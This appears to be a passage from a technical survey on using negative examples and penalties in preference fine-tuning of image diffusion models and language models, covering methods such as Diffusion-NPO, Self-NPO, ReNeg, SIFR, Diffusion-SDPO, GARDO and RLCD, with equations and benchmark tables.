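Zheng and colleagues describe CFG as an offline version of their method, in which the prediction for the prompt is the good side and the prediction for the empty prompt is the bad side. Developers can also keep CFG and improve the prediction that it moves away from.

Wang, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-NPO*, argue that preference fine-tuning overlooks this prediction. After fine-tuning, people usually let the improved generator make both predictions, so the one that guidance subtracts has improved as well. Diffusion-NPO (negative preference optimization) trains a second copy of the generator to make images that people dislike. The sampler then combines the two:

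ε_w = ε_neg(x_t, ∅) + w ( ε_pos(x_t, c) − ε_neg(x_t, ∅) )

The second copy needs no new data or training method. If the method uses a reward R between 0 and 1, it becomes 1 − R. If it uses pairs of images, the preferred and rejected images are swapped. Wang, Shui and colleagues mostly used Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on such pairs without a reward model. DPO makes the preferred image more likely and the rejected one less likely than they are under the reference model.

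The tilted distribution shows why this could have a large effect. Suppose the reward depends only on the image, and preference fine-tuning multiplies the generator's density by exp(R/β), where β is now the weight of a KL penalty. Guidance combines two predictions, raising the density of the first to the power w and that of the second to the power 1 − w. If the same fine-tuned generator makes both predictions, the total power of exp(R/β) is w + (1 − w) = 1, so raising the guidance weight doesn't strengthen the preference. If the second prediction comes from a copy fine-tuned on the opposite preference, the total power is w − (1 − w) = 2w − 1, which is 14 at w = 7.5.

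The same calculation shows that guidance amplifies biases in the preference data along with everything else the data reward. This happens because the second copy learns the exact reverse of the first copy's preferences, including any bias toward saturated colour.

Guidance also becomes unstable when the two predictions differ too much. If their noise were completely independent, the combined variance would be w² + (w − 1)², which is 98.5 at w = 7.5 instead of 1. Wang, Shui and colleagues therefore build the second copy by adding part of the positive fine-tuning to it:

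θ_neg = θ + m η + n δ

θ is the original set of weights, η is the change from ordinary preference training and δ is the change from reversed training. The factors m and n lie between 0 and 1. If the second copy is too similar to the first, the method does little. If it is too different, images become blurred or unnatural.

Even a crude version of the idea produced better images, according to four automatic measures, than using a DPO-trained generator for both predictions. This version used the DPO-trained generator for the first prediction and a blend of 60% of its weights with 40% of the original weights for the second.

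The full method raised the scores of Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL and a video generator, including versions that had already been trained on preferences. For a DPO-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, it won 81.4% of comparisons on PickScore. Training with DPO for ten times as long raised PickScore only from 21.00 to 21.05, while adding Diffusion-NPO raised it to 21.47. Longer training helped more than Diffusion-NPO on ImageReward, where the score peaked at 0.398 after seven times the usual number of steps, compared with 0.309 for the short DPO run with Diffusion-NPO.

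The size of the gain on HPSv2 is less certain. In the main results, the DPO-trained generator scores 25.05 and the version with Diffusion-NPO scores 27.60, a gain of 2.55. Elsewhere in the same paper, the DPO-trained generator scores about 27.2, which would reduce the gain to about 0.4.

### Making the negative model without preference data

*Diffusion-NPO* relies on pairs of images that people have compared. *Self-NPO* (2025) trains a negative model without these comparisons by fine-tuning a copy of the generator on its own output. Generated images are usually worse than real ones, so the copy becomes weaker while remaining similar to the original. To strengthen this effect, the training code generates the images with a negative guidance weight, which pushes them away from their prompts.

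Generating complete images for this purpose would be slow. The code instead adds noise to a real photograph, runs up to five of the sampler's 25 denoising steps, and estimates the finished image x̂ from the resulting noisy image x_t. It then adds more noise to x_t to get x_s and trains the copy, f_θ, to recover the estimate by minimising

‖x̂ − f_θ(x_s, c)‖²

The noise is added to x_t rather than to the estimate x̂ because x̂ is an average of many possible images and therefore too smooth. Adding noise to x̂ directly would give the copy the wrong inputs. *Self-NPO* proves that, with exact predictions, the shortcut has the same optimum as training on fully generated images.

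The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 1.5. The figure for Diffusion-NPO's training compute is from the *Self-NPO* paper. LoRA takes less compute than full fine-tuning because it trains only a small set of added weights.

| Prediction that guidance moves away from | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator, empty prompt | 20.75 | 0.106 | 5.54 | – |
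| Diffusion-NPO | 21.26 | 0.203 | 5.67 | 384, or 154 with LoRA |
| Self-NPO | 21.00 | 0.282 | 5.61 | 2 |

Self-NPO achieves about half of Diffusion-NPO's gain on PickScore and a larger gain on ImageReward, with a small fraction of the compute. Training on fully generated images took 10.4 GPU-hours and gave slightly worse results. The method needs images, though nobody has to compare them, and the experiments with Stable Diffusion used 500,000 pictures from the web.

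In practice, Self-NPO is closer to autoguidance than to preference learning. Autoguidance needs a weaker copy of the main model with the same kind of faults. A model trained on its own images probably meets this condition, because the training exaggerates its existing faults. The collapse of DiffusionNFT without its negative term may be the same process, but there it damages the main model.

On CIFAR10, Self-NPO lowered the FID of a strong generator from 1.85 to 1.75. The improvement is small, but FID avoids the biases of preference models, so the result suggests that the method makes images more like real ones and doesn't just raise their reward model scores.

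Training has to stop early, because a negative model that is too weak makes the guided images worse. *Self-NPO* recommends checking image quality on separate prompts and stopping when it no longer improves. This took 1,000 training steps for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 200 for Stable Diffusion XL.

### Learning a negative prompt from a reward

*ReNeg* trains even less. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ReNeg*, leave the generator unchanged and learn only the text vectors that take the place of the empty prompt in CFG. If n stands for these vectors, the objective is to find

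the n that maximises E_c[ R(c, x̂_0(c, n)) ]

where x̂_0 is the finished image as predicted from a late step of guided sampling. The procedure is that of ReFL, with HPSv2.1 as the reward model, except that the gradient passes through the guidance formula and changes only n. Learning took 4,000 steps with 64 prompts each.

Li and colleagues also offer a version that adjusts n for each prompt, because avoiding "cartoonish" may help with a photograph but not with a cartoon. This takes up to ten more training steps for each new prompt. The table compares both versions with other methods for Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,632 prompts.

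| Method | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 25.67 | 18.40 | 5.23 |
| Handwritten negative prompt | 26.79 | 19.14 | 5.26 |
| ReFL, which trains the generator | 27.97 | 18.17 | 5.48 |
| ReNeg, one vector set for all prompts | 29.16 | 19.90 | 5.45 |
| ReNeg, adjusted for each prompt | 29.84 | 19.97 | 5.50 |

ReNeg raised HPSv2.1 scores more than ReFL did, without changing the generator's weights. However, ReNeg also used HPSv2.1 as its training reward. Its gain on the aesthetic score was smaller and about the same as ReFL's.

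The difference was clearer when Li and colleagues transferred the learned vectors to other generators with the same text encoder. With ControlNet, which makes images that follow a given pose, the HPSv2.1 score rose from 26.83 to 30.79, while PickScore rose only from 19.49 to 19.52, slightly less than with a handwritten negative prompt. Much of the improvement may therefore be specific to HPSv2.1.

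The content of the vectors supports the same conclusion. When Li and colleagues used them as an ordinary prompt, the generator produced images with muted colours and little recognisable content. Guiding away from such images should make colours stronger, and HPSv2.1 is known to overrate strong colours. Li and colleagues report that the guided images are more attractive but sometimes depart from the prompt, and they attribute these departures to the generator's limits.

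### Earlier ways to remove guidance

DiffusionNFT built on earlier methods that trained CFG's effect into the model's weights without using a reward. These methods take their negative signal from images paired with the wrong prompt or from predictions made without a prompt. Like CFG, they therefore steer the model toward images that clearly fit their prompts, without assessing image quality.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*, worked with autoregressive generators, which produce an image token by token. Their method, Condition Contrastive Alignment (CCA), takes real images with their correct labels c and creates negative examples by shuffling the labels within a batch. Let p_θ be the generator in training, p_ref a frozen copy, and

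D(x, c) = β log [ p_θ(x|c) / p_ref(x|c) ]

If s is the logistic function and c' is the wrong label, the loss is

−log s( D(x, c) ) − λ log s( −D(x, c') )

This trains D to tell correct pairs from shuffled ones. With λ = 1, the best possible value of D is log [p(x|c)/p(x)], the same ratio that CFG strengthens. Apart from a normalising constant, the optimum is therefore

p_θ(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) [ p(x|c) / p(x) ]^(1/β)

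which is the target of CFG at w = 1 + 1/β.

One pass through the training data, about 1% of the original training, lowered the FID of the 343-million-parameter generator LlamaGen-L from 19.07 to 3.41 without guidance. For the largest LlamaGen, FID fell from 9.38 to 2.69, compared with 2.18 using CFG. Sampling without guidance took half as much computation as sampling with CFG. As with CFG, images became clearer but less varied, and LlamaGen-L's recall fell from 0.67 to about 0.52.

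The results depend heavily on the form of the loss. When Chen, Su and colleagues used DPO on the same correct and shuffled pairs, LlamaGen-L's FID rose to 61.69. DPO rewards only the difference between the probabilities of correct and shuffled pairs, and in their logs the probability of the correct pairs kept falling. CCA has a separate term for each probability. Directly lowering the probability of shuffled pairs, with no reference model, gave an FID of 12.22, much worse than CCA's.

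Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Generation Without Guidance*, found a simpler method that also works for diffusion models. Their guidance-free training (GFT) starts by rearranging the CFG formula. With τ = 1/w,

ε_θ(x_t, c) = τ ε_w + (1 − τ) ε_θ(x_t, ∅)

The left-hand side is the ordinary prediction for the prompt, which a network can learn from data. So GFT builds this prediction out of a guided network and an unguided one, and trains the combination to predict the noise ε:

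‖ τ ε_w(x_t, c, τ) + (1 − τ) ε_θ(x_t, ∅) − ε ‖²

The gradient passes only through the first term. As in CFG, one network makes both predictions. At the optimum, ε_w equals the prediction that CFG would compute, so GFT has the same sampling error as CFG. DiffusionNFT's v_pos combines predictions in the same way, but uses the old generator's prediction in place of the one for the empty prompt.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues tested GFT on five kinds of generator. Fine-tuning the diffusion model DiT-XL for 2% of its original training gave an FID of 1.99 without guidance, compared with 2.11 for CFG, and halved the computation needed for sampling. Each training update took 10–20% more computation than ordinary CFG training. GFT can also train a generator from scratch, whereas CCA and guidance distillation (training a network to copy a guided generator's output) both require a pretrained one. CCA also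 took 69% more time per update and used 39% more memory than GFT.

### Setting the strength

| Method | What sets the strength | Adjustable after training? | Network runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | β, the update rate of v_old and the length of training | No | 1 |
| Diffusion-NPO | Guidance weight w and mixing factors m and n | Yes | 2 |
| Self-NPO | Guidance weight w | Yes | 2 |
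| ReNeg | Guidance weight w | Yes | 2 |
| CCA | Mainly λ, during training | No | 1 |
| GFT | τ, an input to the network | Yes | 1 |

In the methods that keep CFG, a user can change the guidance weight for each image. With Diffusion-NPO, a higher weight strengthens the influence of both the prompt and the learned preference, so adjusting them separately requires the mixing factors. *Self-NPO* tested its negative model for Stable Diffusion XL at weights from 5 to 9. PickScore improved at every weight, but ImageReward fell slightly at 9. ReNeg kept the weight constant while learning its vectors, so they may work less well at other weights.

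In the experiments, β did not control guidance strength as CCA's formula suggests it should. Chen, Su and colleagues used β = 0.02, which should correspond to a guidance weight of 51, yet they present the resulting images as similar to those from CFG at a weight of 4. They found that changing λ gave more predictable results, though each change requires retraining.

GFT is the only one of these methods that lets a user adjust the strength with a single network run. During training, the network receives a random τ between 0 and 1 and learns the guided prediction for every strength. The user picks τ to set the strength when making an image.

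The same approach would be hard to use in DiffusionNFT. Its formula gives the strength of one update relative to v_old, but v_old changes throughout training, so β acts more like a step size than a guidance weight. Jin and colleagues' method of mixing in the original generator's predictions could still adjust the result, but it would bring back the second network run that DiffusionNFT removed.

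## How penalties destabilise image generators and what restrains them

DiffusionNFT pushes a generator away from its low-reward images by fitting a mirrored prediction to them. A more direct way is to multiply the ordinary flow-matching loss by an image's advantage A, the standardised reward from GRPO:

A ‖v_θ − v‖²

Here v_θ is the predicted velocity and v is the true one. Training on this signed loss reduces the prediction error for above-average images and increases it, without any limit, for below-average ones.

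### A loss with no minimum

Many clean images can lie behind one noisy image. Averaging the signed loss over them gives

m ‖v_θ‖² − 2 n · v_θ + constant

where m is the average of A and n is the average of A times v. If m is negative, the loss falls without limit as the prediction grows.

The example used for DiffusionNFT shows how quickly this happens. A noisy image comes from a good image with probability 0.25, and the velocity is 3 for the good image and −1 for the bad one. With advantages of 1 and −1, the loss is

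0.25 (v_θ − 3)² − 0.75 (v_θ + 1)² = −0.5 v_θ² − 3 v_θ + 1.5

The loss falls from 1.5 at v_θ = 0 to −12 at the good prediction, v_θ = 3. Training should stop there, but the loss keeps falling, to about −5,300 at v_θ = 100. *SIFR* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that wherever m is negative, the only prediction with zero gradient, n/m, is a maximum of the loss, so training moves away from it.

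### What an exact signed flow would generate

The velocity n/m is still useful for sampling, even though training on the signed loss can't find it. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, start with a wanted distribution p+ and an unwanted one p−, and combine them into

(1 + α) p+ − α p−

with α above zero. This signed density adds up to 1, but it is negative where unwanted images are common enough. They apply the flow-matching formula to it and prove where a sampler that starts from noise ends up. Almost every path stays where the signed density is positive. In the region that the samples reach, their density equals the signed density, and everywhere else it is zero.

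Suppose p+ gives 60% to one kind of image and 40% to another, while p− gives them 10% and 90%. With α = 1, the signed density gives them 1.1 and −0.1. The sampler makes only the first kind and leaves out 0.1 of that kind's mass so that the total is 1. The omitted part forms a buffer between the sampled region and the negative one, and its mass always equals the size of the negative mass.

Samples stay out of the negative region because the velocity formula divides by the signed density. Near the boundary, that density approaches zero, so the velocity becomes very large and pushes samples back towards the positive side. The proof assumes exact velocities, Gaussian starting noise and paths that avoid certain irregular points. Real samplers take steps of finite size, so Liao, Su and colleagues cap this push.

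The same velocity can be written as guidance away from p− with the weight

α r / (1 + α − α r)

where r is the ratio of p− to p+ at the current noise level. With α = 1, the weight is about 0.05 at r = 0.1, 1 at r = 1 and 19 at r = 1.9. Like Dynamic Negative Guidance, this pushes hard only where the unwanted distribution is relevant. It also avoids the over-penalising of the earlier Gaussian example, because the difference between two tiny densities, unlike their ratio, is always tiny.

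The method lowered FID on ImageNet from 2.38 with ordinary CFG to 1.82, using 16 network evaluations per image. It needed an extra classifier to estimate r, which took about 10% of the generator's pretraining compute. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, it reduced the success rate of prompts designed to produce nudity from 15.2% to 6.3%, while CLIP and aesthetic scores stayed similar. Liao, Su and colleagues also used the training set itself as the unwanted distribution, to stop a generator from copying it. They tested this on starting noise that had led to the closest copies. Their method protected against copying nearly as well as an earlier method, SPELL, and had an FID of 2.03, compared with 7.41 for SPELL.

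These results concern sampling, so they don't show that training on the signed loss is safe. The theorem also doesn't apply to ordinary advantages, because they average zero and the signed density they define therefore adds up to zero instead of 1. Adding a positive constant to every advantage fixes this, and a pull towards a reference model has much the same effect.

### The pull inside existing methods

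Liao, Xu and colleagues show that several successful methods already train on the signed loss together with such a pull. Their main examples are DiffusionNFT, Reinforce Adjoint Matching (RAM) and Advantage Weighted Matching (AWM). The losses of DiffusionNFT and RAM are ordinary squared errors, and the signed weights appear only in their gradients.

RAM, for example, trains the generator to match the target

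v_orig + η A (v − v_rec)

where v_orig is the original generator's prediction, v_rec is a recent version's prediction and η is a positive setting. The code treats the target as fixed. Apart from a factor of 2, the gradient of the squared error is

η A (v_θ − v) − η A (v_θ − v_rec) + (v_θ − v_orig)

The first term is the gradient of a signed loss, and the other two come from squared distances to the recent and original versions. The table gives the corresponding weights for all three methods, where t is the share of noise and β is a different setting in each method.

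| Method | Signed loss | Distance from a recent version | Distance from the original | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionNFT | βA | β(β − A) | 0 | β² |
| RAM | ηA | −ηA | 1 | 1 |
| AWM | tA | tβ | 0 | t(A + β) |

The sum replaces A as the coefficient of ‖v_θ‖², so the loss has a minimum when the sum is positive. The sum is positive for DiffusionNFT and RAM whatever the advantage, but for AWM it is positive only where the average advantage is above −β.

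A minimum can still be far from the starting point. For example, RAM uses an η of 100 or 1,000 but gives the distance from the original generator a weight of only 1, so its targets can be far from anything the original would predict.

### A budget for drift

Liao, Xu and colleagues, at NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin, replace these built-in pulls with an explicit limit. Their method, Stable Signed Flow Reinforcement (SIFR), minimises the signed loss in each round on the condition that

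average of ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² ≤ δ

The reference model v_ref makes the training images. Its weights are a running average of the generator's weights, and each round replaces half of the old average with the generator's current weights. The budget δ is proportional to the original generator's ordinary loss on its own images and stays fixed throughout training.

To enforce the budget, the code adds λ‖v_θ − v_ref‖² to the loss. After each round, it compares a moving average of the measured drift, D, with the budget and changes log λ by

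τ (D/δ − 1)

where τ is a step size and the bracket can't go outside the range from −1 to 1. The multiplier λ therefore rises when the generator drifts too far and falls when it has room to spare.

With this term, the best prediction is

(n + λ v_ref) / (m + λ)

provided that m + λ is positive. In the example, v_ref = 0, so the best prediction is 1.5/(λ − 0.5). It is 15 at λ = 0.6, 3 at λ = 1 and 1 at λ = 2, and no best prediction exists at λ = 0.5 or below.

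If the reference model predicts its own images correctly, the pull is equivalent to adding λ to every advantage. At λ = 1, advantages of 1 and −1 become weights of 2 and 0, so the result is exactly the good prediction. For nearly clean images, a stable optimum requires every image's weight, its advantage plus λ, to be at least zero. Liao, Xu and colleagues conclude that negative weights act only while training approaches such an optimum.

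### Results from 2.5 to 64 billion parameters

Liao, Xu and colleagues compared SIFR with DiffusionNFT and RAM on three generators: Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (2.5 billion parameters), FLUX.2 Klein (9 billion) and NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Super Text2Image (64 billion). The table shows results after 500 rounds of training on the sum of PickScore, HPSv2.1 and a CLIP reward. HPSv3 was not part of the training reward.

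| Generator | Measure | Before | DiffusionNFT | RAM | SIFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 21.78 | 23.06 | 23.37 | 23.76 |
| SD 3.5 Medium | HPSv3 | 9.18 | 10.52 | 11.92 | 12.12 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | PickScore | 21.82 | 23.69 | 23.26 (round 300) | 24.00 |
| FLUX.2 Klein | HPSv3 | 9.47 | 12.20 | 11.64 (round 300) | 12.86 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | PickScore | 22.27 | 23.46 | 23.70 | 24.07 |
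| Cosmos 3 Super | HPSv3 | 9.12 | 10.76 | 11.40 | 11.95 |

RAM's results for FLUX.2 Klein are from round 300 because its training collapsed after that. The collapse occurred only with the combined reward. With PickScore alone, RAM completed 500 rounds on the same generator and scored higher than DiffusionNFT (23.95 against 23.68). RAM's loss has a minimum in both cases, so a minimum alone doesn't guarantee stable training. The weak pull towards the original generator may have caused the collapse, but Liao, Xu and colleagues don't test this.

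SIFR's lead grew in longer runs. Over 2,000 rounds on Cosmos 3 with PickScore as the reward, DiffusionNFT and RAM levelled off near 24.4, while SIFR passed that value in about a quarter of the rounds and kept rising. With rewards for legible text and for GenEval, all three methods came close to the maximum, and SIFR had the best score in five of six comparisons. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, SIFR reached a text accuracy of 0.97 in 40 rounds, while DiffusionNFT took 80 and RAM took 160.

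Stable training doesn't correct a flawed reward. When Liao, Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore alone and tested it on a separate set of prompts, the CLIP score for how well images matched their prompts fell from 0.287 to 0.278 with DiffusionNFT, 0.274 with RAM and 0.269 with SIFR. SIFR had the largest drop even though it raised the training reward most. All the evidence on image quality comes from learned reward models, with no human ratings and no measure of variety.

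### Removing the negative weights

In the most informative ablation, Liao, Xu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with every negative advantage set to zero and everything else unchanged. The model collapsed both with and without the drift penalty. It also collapsed in a separate run that kept the negative advantages but did not limit drift.

| Weight of below-average images | No limit on drift | Limit on drift |
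|---|---|---|
| Zero | Collapsed | Collapsed |
| Negative | Collapsed | Stable |

The negative weights therefore did something the drift penalty couldn't, but they still needed the penalty. The evidence covers one generator and one reward, but it agrees with Zheng and colleagues' finding that removing the negative term from DiffusionNFT made rewards collapse.

Liao, Xu and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to repeated reweighting, which concentrates the distribution. If two images start out equally likely and have rewards of 1.1 and 1, after 100 rounds of weighting by reward the first is about 14,000 times as likely as the second. But SIFR in effect repeatedly weights images by A + λ, which also concentrates the distribution, so concentration alone can't explain why only the runs without negative weights failed under the drift limit.

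The explanation suggested for DiffusionNFT's collapse, that a generator learns the errors in its own images, may apply here too. Let v_self be the correct average velocity for the images that the generator currently makes, and let C be the covariance between advantage and velocity. Then n = m v_self + C, and the best prediction differs from the reference by

[ C + m (v_self − v_ref) ] / (m + λ)

The first part moves the generator towards better images, and the second moves it towards its own output, including its errors. With signed advantages, m averages zero, so the second part should largely cancel. It should not cancel when all negative advantages are set to zero, because m is then never negative. A larger λ slows the resulting build-up of errors but doesn't reverse it, and the reference model gradually picks up the same errors.

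In another ablation, on FLUX.2 Klein, setting the strength of the pull with the adaptive multiplier led to a higher final reward than any of five fixed values between 0.01 and 0.5. In a separate ablation on Cosmos 3, SIFR's images without CFG had higher rewards than DiffusionNFT's and RAM's images with CFG, so training on negative examples again partly replaced guidance.

### Does SRPO need a restraint?

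Shen and colleagues claim that SRPO needs no KL penalty. SRPO's negative term is in the reward rather than the loss. With a CLIP-based reward model, the relative reward is bounded, so SRPO's objective can't improve without limit. The instability of the signed loss therefore doesn't carry over to SRPO.

SIFR's ablation weakens the broader idea that a negative term can replace other restraints. The negative weights and the drift limit had separate functions, and training failed when either was removed. SRPO had no explicit limit on drift, but its short run and low learning rate had a similar effect. Training on SRPO's relative reward with a signed loss would give below-average images negative weights, and would then need a restraint like SIFR's.

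### Pushing rejected images too hard

Training on pairs of images can go wrong in a similar way. Diffusion-DPO, the version of DPO for diffusion models, adds noise to a preferred image and a rejected one and measures how well the generator predicts the noise in each. Let L_w and L_l be its squared errors for the preferred and rejected images, each minus the reference model's error. If s is the logistic function, the loss is

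−log s( −β (L_w − L_l) )

The loss depends only on the difference between the errors. If L_w rises by 0.1 and L_l rises by 0.3, the loss falls even though the generator has become worse at both images.

*Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports this in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Both errors tended to rise during training while the gap between them widened, and in long runs the images became oversaturated and developed texture artifacts. Unlike the signed loss, this loss can't fall below zero, and its gradient fades as the gap widens, but these properties didn't keep the error on the preferred images from rising.

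Their correction limits how strongly each update pushes the rejected image away. If g_w and g_l are the gradients of the two errors, and λ now scales the push from the rejected image, a small step of size η changes L_w by about

−η ( |g_w|² − λ g_w · g_l )

This is zero or negative, meaning that the preferred image gets no worse, as long as

λ ≤ |g_w|² / (g_w · g_l)

The push needs no limit when g_w · g_l is zero or negative, because it then doesn't increase the preferred image's error. For g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the limit is 0.5, so pushing at full strength would increase that error.

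Computing these gradients for all the network's weights raised the time per training step from 183 to 314 seconds. Fu and colleagues therefore use gradients with respect to the network's output, which took 184 seconds per step and gave almost the same results. To allow for the approximation, they multiply the limit by 1 − μ, where μ is a safety margin between 0 and 1.

The table shows rewards for the HPSv2 test prompts. Supervised fine-tuning, included for comparison, has no rejected images to push away.

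| Generator and training | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.209 | 0.270 | −0.05 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 0.217 | 0.284 | 0.66 |
| + Diffusion-DPO | 0.213 | 0.274 | 0.17 |
| + Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.217 | 0.283 | 0.62 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 0.229 | 0.290 | 0.90 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 0.223 | 0.288 | 0.85 |
| + Diffusion-DPO | 0.229 | 0.293 | 1.02 |
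| + Diffusion-DPO with safeguard | 0.231 | 0.294 | 1.03 |

The safeguard helped in both generators, but on Stable Diffusion 1.5 it did only about as well as supervised fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues set μ to 0.9 there, so whenever the gradients conflicted, the push was at most a tenth of the estimated limit. Much of the gain may therefore come from nearly switching off the negative signal. The results on Stable Diffusion XL are better evidence that rejected images are useful, because supervised fine-tuning made that generator worse, while the safeguarded method, with μ at 0.6, improved it.

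The safeguard also worked on Ovis-U1, a 3.6-billion-parameter model that generates and edits images. It raised the model's HPSv2 reward from 0.299 to 0.308, while ordinary DPO reached only 0.300. In longer training on Stable Diffusion 1.5, rewards levelled off or fell under Diffusion-DPO, but with the safeguard they kept rising before settling at a higher level. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee holds only for small steps. It also concerns prediction error rather than visual quality.

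### Penalising only suspicious rewards

A limit on drift restrains real improvements and exploited reward errors alike. *GARDO* instead applies a KL penalty only to images whose reward looks unreliable. It measures an image's uncertainty as the share of other images in the batch that it outscores on the training reward, minus the average share that it outscores on two other reward models, ImageReward and an aesthetic predictor. An image that outscores 95% of the batch on the training reward but 40% and 50% on the other two has an uncertainty of 0.5. The penalty initially applies to the most uncertain 10% of images.

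The method also resets the reference model to the current generator when the divergence passes a threshold, or after at most 100 training steps. To preserve variety, it multiplies each positive advantage by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour among images for the same prompt, measured with the vision network DINOv3. It leaves negative advantages unchanged, so a poor image gains nothing from being unusual. Nearest-neighbour distances are usually below 1, so the formula mainly reduces the advantage of near-duplicates, and it also makes negative advantages relatively stronger.

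The table gives results for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval. Diversity is the average distance between images for the same prompt.

| Training | Steps | GenEval | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.95 | 6.73 | 15.6 |
| GRPO, KL penalty on every image | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity term | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 20.0 |
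| GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 25.0 |
| DiffusionNFT, no KL penalty | 400 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 11.8 |
| DiffusionNFT, KL penalty on every image | 400 | 0.72 | 11.51 | 13.9 |
| DiffusionNFT with GARDO | 400 | 0.95 | 12.17 | 14.6 |

With GRPO, the selective penalty kept the full gain on GenEval and avoided most of the loss in HPSv3. Penalising every image preserved more of the HPSv3 score but slowed learning. The same trade-off appeared when the researchers trained the generator to draw one to nine objects and then asked for ten. GARDO produced the right number 38% of the time, compared with 28% for GRPO without a penalty and 9% for GRPO with a strong penalty on every image.

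DiffusionNFT's built-in pull kept training from diverging, but HPSv3 still fell by 42% and diversity by 46%. The pull is towards a recent version of the generator, so it limits how fast the generator changes but not how far it eventually moves from the original. SIFR's default budget has the same weakness, although developers can add a second budget measured from the original generator. Adding GARDO to DiffusionNFT fixed the fall in HPSv3 but recovered little of the lost diversity.

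The gain in diversity under GRPO is less certain than it looks, because GARDO measures it with the same DINOv3 features that its training rewards. The uncertainty test also misses errors that all three reward models share. If all three overrate saturated colour, their scores for a saturated image agree, and the image avoids the penalty.

### Rewards that rise too steeply

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (Kim and Sim, 2026) changes the reward and sets no limit on drift. It compares reward hacking to adversarial attacks, in which tiny changes to an image fool a classifier. If a slight change to the pixels raises the reward sharply, the increase probably doesn't reflect better quality.

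Their method replaces an image's reward with the lowest reward among very similar images. One step against the reward's gradient g approximates this minimum:

r( x − ρ g/|g| ) ≈ r(x) − ρ |g|

The setting ρ is the step size. With ρ = 0.01, an image with a reward of 0.30 and a gradient of length 3 has a worst-case reward of about 0.27. Another image with a reward of 0.29 and a gradient of length 0.5 has a worst-case reward of about 0.285, so it now ranks higher. The method also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward before it computes each update.

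In support of the idea, Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2 and tracked how sharply the reward changed around its images. This sharpness correlated at −0.80 with PickScore and −0.67 with ImageReward. But the measurements come from successive stages of training, so sharpness and quality could both have changed over time without one causing the other.

The table shows the effect on four methods that differentiate the reward. AlignProp backpropagates through a random number of final steps, and DRTune through an evenly spaced tenth of the steps. Each cell gives the result without the new reward, then with it. Before training, the generator scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1 and 20.55 on PickScore.

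| Method | HPSv2.1 (training reward) | PickScore |
|---|---|---|
| DRaFT-LV | 26.87 → 28.28 | 20.67 → 20.91 |
| AlignProp | 24.93 → 32.02 | 20.21 → 21.53 |
| ReFL | 34.95 → 35.81 | 21.96 → 22.13 |
| DRTune | 34.93 → 35.57 | 21.91 → 21.92 |

AlignProp showed the clearest reward hacking, raising HPSv2.1 while lowering PickScore below its starting value, and it gained the most from the new method. Other gains were smaller: on FLUX.1-dev, the method raised ReFL's HPSv2.1 score only from 30.16 to 30.32 and its PickScore from 22.57 to 22.64. In a study with 17 people, most choices favoured images from the new method, but Kim and Sim consider the study too small to be conclusive.

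Smoothing the reward doesn't reliably keep the generator close to its starting point. With smoothing, the FID between images made before and after training fell from 76.4 to 48.7 for ReFL but rose from 88.8 to 92.9 for DRTune. Smoothing may also do little against a broad, smooth bias. If a reward model gives steadily more reward for stronger colour, the worst-case reward of a saturated image is still high. A contrast between two descriptions could cancel such a bias but could leave steep, exploitable directions in place, so the two approaches might complement each other.

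## Penalising unwanted text in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer, whereas the probability of an image from a diffusion model is much harder to calculate. Developers can therefore contrast a wanted description with an unwanted one without a separate reward model. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2021 and 2024, using models that are small and old by today's standards. More recent work mostly studies how a penalty affects the model's other probabilities.

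### Opposed prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) uses opposed prompts to make training data. A model answers the same question twice, for example once with a note asking for a harmless answer and once with a note asking for a harmful one. The code labels the first answer as preferred without checking it. A reward model learns from these pairs, and PPO, a policy-gradient method, then trains the language model on the reward with a KL penalty.

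The two notes should be worded as similarly as possible so that the answers differ in harmlessness and not in style or length. SRPO repeats the user's prompt in both descriptions for a similar reason. If a feature appears equally often in both answers, the comparison gives the reward model no signal to prefer it.

Yang and colleagues compared RLCD with two alternatives. In RLAIF, the model judges which of two answers to the same neutral prompt is better. In context distillation, the model learns only from answers to the positive prompt. The table gives average human ratings, with RLCD's listed first. Yang and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with all three methods, but for the last two columns a larger model generated the training data.

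| Comparison | Harmlessness, 7B data | Helpfulness, 7B data | Harmlessness, 30B data | Helpfulness, 30B data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCD and RLAIF | 5.62 / 3.38 | 5.88 / 3.12 | 4.71 / 4.29 | 4.51 / 4.49 |
| RLCD and context distillation | 4.51 / 4.49 | 5.73 / 3.27 | 4.80 / 4.20 | 5.72 / 3.28 |

RLCD's lead over RLAIF almost disappeared with the larger model, presumably because that model was a better judge. A rough comparison with context distillation suggests that the negative answers improve helpfulness a lot but harmlessness only a little.

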